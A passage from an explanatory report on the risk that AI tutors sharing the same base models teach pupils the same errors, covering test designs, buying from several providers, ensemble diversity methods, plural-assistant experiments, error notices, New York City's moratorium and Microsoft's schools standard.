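| Problem with a checkable solution | What is 3 ÷ 1/4? | Another method |
| Open design problem | Design a bridge made of 20 straws | Another approach |
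| History or society | Why did Japan surrender in 1945? | Another accurate perspective |
| Creative writing | Start a ghost story | Another plot, setting or genre |
| Advice or opinion | Is it wrong to eat meat? | Another view |

Jain and colleagues asked 22 people whether pairs of answers differed in a meaningful way. When AI models were given the type of request and judged the same pairs, their judgments had a correlation of about 0.9 with people's, compared with about 0.8 for embedding similarity and 0.65 for shared vocabulary. But the study left out problems with checkable solutions because the participants lacked the mathematics, so it provides no evidence on the type of request most relevant to a maths tutor. It also compared answers from a single model, and tutors from different companies might differ in other ways.

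Someone still has to decide which questions are matters of opinion. If a tester puts the causes of the Holocaust in that category, a tutor could score well by offering denial as another view.

### A test plan in six steps

The measurement should start with questions from the curricula that pupils follow, including the follow-up questions they ask when they are confused. Most of the cost is teachers' time. Checking the answer key for 4,000 questions at five minutes each would take about 330 hours, before anyone grades the tutors' answers. Published exam questions can make tutors look more accurate than they are, because the models may have been trained on them. Questions chosen because models fail them exaggerate shared errors.

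The tester then needs to find out how much students use each tutor. A survey of which tutor students use is fairly cheap, but the shared-error rate depends on each tutor's share of questions, not its share of users. If 60 students ask tutor A one question a week and 40 ask tutor B four, A has most of the users but B answers 73% of the questions. Students also can't say which base model answered them. Providers can, and without their records a tester may count two brands that use the same model as independent. The tester needs to update the shares whenever a popular product changes its model.

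Before looking at any results, the testers should state their null model for how often independent tutors would agree. This takes only an analyst's time, but the choice of model can suggest a monoculture that isn't there or hide a real one, as the dispute over question difficulty showed. Testers should therefore report results under at least two null models, alongside how often teachers make the same mistakes.

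The fourth step compares the instructional forms of the tutors' exercises with those in the material pupils would otherwise get. People can label the exercises using codebooks from earlier studies. A sample of 400 exercises per tutor would give the share of computing tasks to within about five percentage points, and labelling each sample would take under seven hours at a minute per exercise. Rare forms need a larger sample, because a form that makes up 2% of exercises would appear only about eight times in 400. The wording of the request also matters, because a tutor may set varied work when a tester asks for variety but fifty calculations when a pupil asks for "some practice."

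For disputed questions, testers should put each question to each tutor many times in fresh conversations and separately record each answer's verdict, its arguments and any refusal. Fifty questions, five tutors and 20 repetitions produce 5,000 answers, which would take one person about 170 hours to read at two minutes each. An argument that never appears in 20 repetitions could still appear in up to 14% of the tutor's answers to that question. Fresh conversations also won't show whether a tutor tailors its answers to a pupil's past chats, and the choice of questions reflects the testers' view of what is disputed.

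The last and most expensive step is a randomised trial, like the missing classroom experiment on shared tutors, with an unaided test several weeks later to measure how many of the errors pupils keep. If whole classes are assigned to each group, the trial needs more than the earlier estimate of about 200 pupils per group, because classmates' results are correlated. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, each group needs 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times as many pupils, or about 680 in 27 classes.

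A company may want to save that money by having a language model play the pupil. Simulated pupils are cheap and can repeat a lesson exactly, but Adak and colleagues warn that they can make mistakes and learn in unrealistic ways. A simulated pupil may already share the tutor's misconceptions, in which case it can't be used to measure whether a real pupil would pick them up.

Real trials can take so long that companies may have replaced the tutors by the time the results are published. Northcutt and colleagues give this as one reason for testing people immediately. Pupils assigned to one tutor may also use another at home, which would make the groups look more alike than they should. And a trial in a few dozen classes can't reproduce a country in which parents, older siblings and new teachers all learned from the same tutor. Someone who learned the subject another way can still correct pupils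 in the trial, so the trial may understate how long a shared error would last.

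## What schools, governments and developers can do

Schools are choosing AI tutors now, before anyone has run a trial to measure how many shared errors pupils keep. Schools can buy tutors that make different mistakes, developers can build products that give pupils more than one answer, and teachers or providers can correct false answers afterwards. Governments can set rules for all of this or temporarily keep AI tutors out of classrooms.

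### Buying from more than one provider

Critics of concentration favour using several providers. Creel and Hellman's advice to pick at random among equally good models is one version of this. One objection is that the second-best tutor makes more mistakes than the best. Whether a school should accept those extra mistakes depends on how many of them pupils catch.

Suppose half the pupils use each of two tutors, and everyone compares answers with a classmate who has the other one. Write e for the better tutor's error rate, ē for the average of the two rates, and s for the share of questions on which both give the same wrong answer. If the classmates correct a share c of the errors that they can see they disagree about, the average pupil ends up wrong on

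$$s+(1-c)(\bar e-s)$$

Splitting the class beats giving everyone the better tutor when

$$c>\frac{\bar e-e}{\bar e-s}$$

Consider two tutors that are wrong on 4% and 6% of questions and share an error on 1.5%. Splitting a class evenly between them leaves pupils with fewer errors than giving everyone the more accurate tutor only if classmates correct more than about 29% of the errors that just one tutor makes. If the tutors share an error on 3% of questions, classmates would have to correct more than 50%. If the tutors are equally accurate, any correction by classmates makes the split worthwhile.

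A district that uses two tutors can also choose whether to split them within classes or between schools. In a class of thirty split evenly between two tutors, 52% of possible pairs of classmates have different tutors. If each school uses only one tutor, no classmates do, even if each tutor still teaches half the district's pupils. Splitting by school makes it easier to compare results, while splitting within a class makes it easier for pupils to correct one another but leaves the teacher with two sets of explanations. A district could also swap tutors every year, which would give the boy who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger something like a new teacher.

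Each extra provider means another contract, another privacy review and more staff training. The benefit of adding one may also be shrinking. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers picked out of texts. Two models from 2024 agreed 1.4 times as much as two readers did, and two from 2026 agreed 4.4 times as much. Models that pick the same sentences don't necessarily make the same mistakes, but a school that bought two tutors for their differences should test them again when either model changes.

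### Choosing models for how differently they err

A developer can put each question to several models and take a vote. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* tests a way to pick the models without an answer key. It uses file compression, which saves space by finding repeated patterns. Write C(x) for the compressed size of answer x, and C(xy) for the compressed size of two answers joined together. The distance between them is

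$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

If two answers each compress to 1,000 bytes and together compress to 1,600, the distance is 0.6. Two answers built the same way would have a smaller distance, because the program can reuse patterns from the first to compress the second. Length and spelling also affect the distance, so the researchers scrambled each answer 20 times and removed the part of the distance they could predict from the scrambled versions.

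They measured these distances on 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests. Then they chose groups of five dissimilar models, had each group vote on unrelated test questions and compared the results with those of random groups of equal accuracy.

| Majority vote, per 100 questions | Groups chosen for diversity | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |

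On the remaining questions, no three models agreed. Choosing models for diversity removed about one wrong answer in ten, which is worthwhile for a developer because the method needs only ordinary answers from each model. But the errors that worry critics most, where all five models are wrong, fell by only 0.39 questions per 100. Requiring four models to agree made the diverse groups answer fewer questions without making their answers more reliable. If every pupil used the same five-model product, they would all get the same remaining wrong answers.

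A company could instead train several versions of its own model, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* shows mathematically why that may not be enough. Retraining on the same data can remove errors that arise from chance in the training process, but not errors caused by gaps in the data. Suppose one pupil in 10,000 has a particular misconception, and a company trains on the work of 20,000 randomly chosen pupils. There is a 14% chance that the data contains no example of the misconception, in which case every version trained on that data has the same gap. With three separate samples of that size, the chance that none contains an example is about 0.2%, but the company has to collect three times as much data.

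### Several voices in one session

A product can also let one pupil talk to several AI characters. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) gave 315 American adults a short lesson on two maths problems like those in the SAT, a college entrance exam. One group had a tutor called Bob, who gave hints. A second group talked to two simulated classmates. Alice understood the ideas but made arithmetic slips, while Charlie calculated correctly but misused formulas. A third group had all three characters, and a fourth had no help. After a minute of Tetris, everyone solved two similar problems alone.

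| Help during the lesson | Correct without help |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Alice and Charlie | 48% |
| Bob | 59% |
| Bob, Alice and Charlie | 65% |

The tutor clearly helped. The extra six points from adding the classmates could easily be due to chance, since each group gave only about 160 test answers and reliably detecting such a difference would take roughly 1,000 per group. The researchers had wanted about 600 participants, but nearly half of the 614 they recruited failed checks for inattentive people and bots.

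Unlike pupils with a real faulty tutor, participants knew in advance what each classmate tended to get wrong. Even so, they rated Alice more harshly than Charlie on nearly every quality. Kumar and colleagues suggest that arithmetic errors are easier to spot than conceptual ones. If so, practising on deliberate mistakes may help pupils catch arithmetic slips more than misconceptions like the false account of lift. All three characters ran on GPT-5.2, so they could not expose a mistake built into that model.

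In a second experiment, 247 adults wrote short essays alone, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both in different roles. For an argumentative essay, one assistant might raise counterarguments while the other checked the logic. People who used one assistant had slightly more similar ideas than people who wrote alone (average similarity 0.748 versus 0.735). The average for people who used both was 0.737.

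Some people in the single-assistant group used Claude and others used ChatGPT, as in a class whose pupils use different brands, yet the group's ideas still converged. Using two assistants may have worked better because it combined two models, or because each model had a different job. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the difference between using one assistant and two was not quite statistically significant. People with two assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused more often.

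Another option is to show pupils where models agree and disagree. The French government's *compar:IA* (2026) puts two unnamed models' answers side by side, but its purpose is to collect people's preferences, and users have to spot the differences themselves. Suppose a tutoring product marked the differences for pupils, using two models that are each wrong on 5% of questions. If both are wrong on 2% of questions, and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they would disagree on about 7 questions in 100. A pupil who checked those questions could catch an average of 3.8 of each model's 5 errors.

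The other 1.2 errors would carry a sign that the models agree. Tsuchiya and Baba found that people rely too much on advisers who agree, which suggests that such a sign could make pupils less careful. A product could avoid this by flagging only disagreements.

### Teachers and approved course material

Both sides like the idea of teachers checking what tutors say, and the supervised LearnLM trial shows that this can work when a teacher reads every message. A classroom teacher can't do that, because if thirty pupils each get ten replies in a lesson, reading them all at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes. A teacher could more realistically read a sample, pick an explanation that several pupils received and ask the class whether it is true. For lift, the teacher could ask why the air flowing over a wing should have to rejoin the air flowing under it. This takes lesson time, but it can catch errors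 that every tutor makes.

Schools can also make a tutor answer from approved course material, which should help most on topics where models are least accurate. This also makes teaching more uniform, because tutors from different providers will repeat the same textbook, including any errors in it, such as the tongue map. Suppose ten tutors are each wrong on 5% of questions, and approved material cuts that to 0.5%. Pupils would have a tenth as many false beliefs, but if the remaining errors came from the material, all ten tutors would share them.

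That exchange is usually a good one for facts but a worse one for disputed questions, because whoever approves the material also chooses which arguments every tutor will present. A ministry could approve several texts on the bombing of Hiroshima and let teachers choose among them. Classes would then start from different arguments, and a teacher who knew the other texts could point out what the chosen one left out.

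### Telling pupils that a lesson was wrong

If a tutor has taught something false, its provider could publish what the tutor said, when it said it and the correct explanation. No provider could do this for every mistake. A national tutor that answered ten million questions a week and got 2% wrong would give 200,000 wrong answers a week, and nobody would read that many notices. A sensible rule would cover only errors that a tutor repeats in most new conversations about a topic on the curriculum.

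In September 2026, Microsoft signed a contract with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training body backed by the American Federation of Teachers. The academy's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) requires a provider to warn students that answers may be wrong and to take "appropriate corrective action" when it learns of a significant problem. The provider must notify a school of a data breach within 72 hours, but none of the contract's ten principles requires it to tell students that they were taught something false.

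The contract's privacy rules also make individual corrections harder. They bar a provider from using student conversations to train or benchmark its models, and they let schools have conversations deleted after each session. These are good protections, but deletion can leave no record of who heard a false explanation. Notifying every class taking the course would avoid this problem. Schools also own the conversations and can export them, so a district that keeps them for a while could search for repeated errors itself.

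Notices about teaching errors cost little to send, but they embarrass the company and might encourage lawsuits, so few companies are likely to send them voluntarily. The contract already requires a public page that lists past security incidents, and teaching errors could go on the same page.

### New York City's moratorium and pilots

New York City has stopped the use of student-facing generative AI, including AI tutors, in classes from 2-K (for two-year-olds) through eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). This affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two thirds of the total. There are exceptions for assistive technology and for pupils still learning English.

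Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in five pilots, under a trained teacher's direct supervision.

| Pilot | What students do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Get step-by-step maths coaching and explain their reasoning | 20 minutes a week |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise with texts or videos that the teacher chose | One or two short sessions a week |
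| Playlab | Use apps made for an assignment and check AI output for bias | Two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Build an AI project about a community problem | One period a week |

The campaigner Haimson asked for a two-year pause on the use of generative AI and no new contracts for products that use AI (*Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*).

The moratorium keeps people in charge of teaching during the school day, so pupils' sources stay partly independent of one another. It can't stop a twelve-year-old from using ChatGPT at home. Teachers can also still plan lessons with AI, though *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* makes them responsible for the accuracy of what they produce. The moratorium hurts pupils who would have learned from a good AI tutor and have no other tutor, but results from schools are still too mixed to show how much.

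The pilots could help answer that question, but their design makes it difficult. Schools apply to take part, so pilot classes may have keener teachers than the rest. The city is still developing what it calls a limited evaluation plan, and the advisory coalition reports in April 2027, before the school year ends. If more classes apply than there are places, the city could choose among them by lottery and give everyone the same unaided test, which would make the pilots a fair trial at little cost.

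### Microsoft's commitments and the response

Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, a summary of the September contract, offers its protections to every American school district from 1 November 2026. Districts can add them to existing agreements without renegotiating. On 2 December Microsoft published a guide for families and schools. THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026) describes a control that lets a district restrict students to Copilot's study mode, which also blocks the general chatbot, including in Microsoft's Edge browser. Students using a school account therefore can't leave study mode with one click, but they can still open another chatbot on their phones.

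The contract forbids companion-style features designed to keep students engaged for longer than the task requires, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing the version of a tutor that students return to more often. It also requires Microsoft to pay for an independent, peer-reviewed study of how its products perform for different groups of students, and the researchers control the questions and the publication. But only the academy can enforce that requirement, and the study doesn't have to measure whether students learn the same errors.

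Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn parent who campaigned for the city's moratorium, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" because they don't deal with AI's effects on learning and well-being. By then, about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had shown interest. The campaign group Fairplay applauded the unions that negotiated the terms, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*. Clancy is right that the contract is mainly about data. But enforceable rights to see, export and delete that data are worth having, and schools need some of them for other remedies.

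Anthropic has since joined. AFT president Randi Weingarten told Education Week (2026) that she wants an industry standard and will keep pressing for federal and state laws.

### No purchasing rule on concentration

No purchasing or audit rule seems to address concentration directly. New York's software review covers privacy and security. Samuels promises to add bias and teaching effectiveness, but has not promised to check how many pupils depend on one model. The city's announcement doesn't name the base models behind its five pilots, so some of them could share a model. The certifications in Microsoft's contract mostly concern how a company manages data and security, and none tests whether its software's explanations are true.

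A useful rule would have to be based on the number of base models rather than brands. Suppliers would name the base model, give notice before replacing it, and let outside researchers test it and save the answers. This would be a very small burden for suppliers. The September contract already requires a public list of the other companies that handle student data. A tutoring firm that sends pupils' questions to OpenAI should therefore have to list OpenAI, though not the model that answers them.

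The right to leave a provider also matters, because a list of alternatives is of little use to a school that can't switch. The contract prohibits barriers that make it materially harder or more expensive to move to another provider. By contrast, Keierleber reports that Google, the leading supplier of education technology to American schools, told districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features, and that 39 Democrats in Washington have asked federal regulators to investigate.

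### What both sides could accept

Defenders of shared tutors argue that one system is easier to inspect and correct. Companies would make this true in practice, without giving up anything defenders care about, if they named their base models, announced repeated errors and let researchers test the tutors. Both defenders and critics should also want tests that students take without AI help, exercises in several instructional forms and contracts that schools can leave. Both could support a lottery for scarce pilot places, since each side expects the results to favour its own view.

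Other remedies involve a real sacrifice, and whether they are worth it depends on evidence that the two sides dispute.

| Remedy | What a school gives up | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting pupils between providers | Some accuracy, if one tutor is better | How often the tutors share errors and how often pupils correct each other |
| Simulated classmates who make mistakes | Some of the pupil's time and attention | Whether the six-point lead holds in a larger trial |
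| One approved text for a disputed topic | Variety between classes | Whether a shared selection of arguments changes pupils' opinions over several years |
| A moratorium for younger pupils | Help for those with no other tutor | Whether pupils learn more with the tutors schools would really use than without them |
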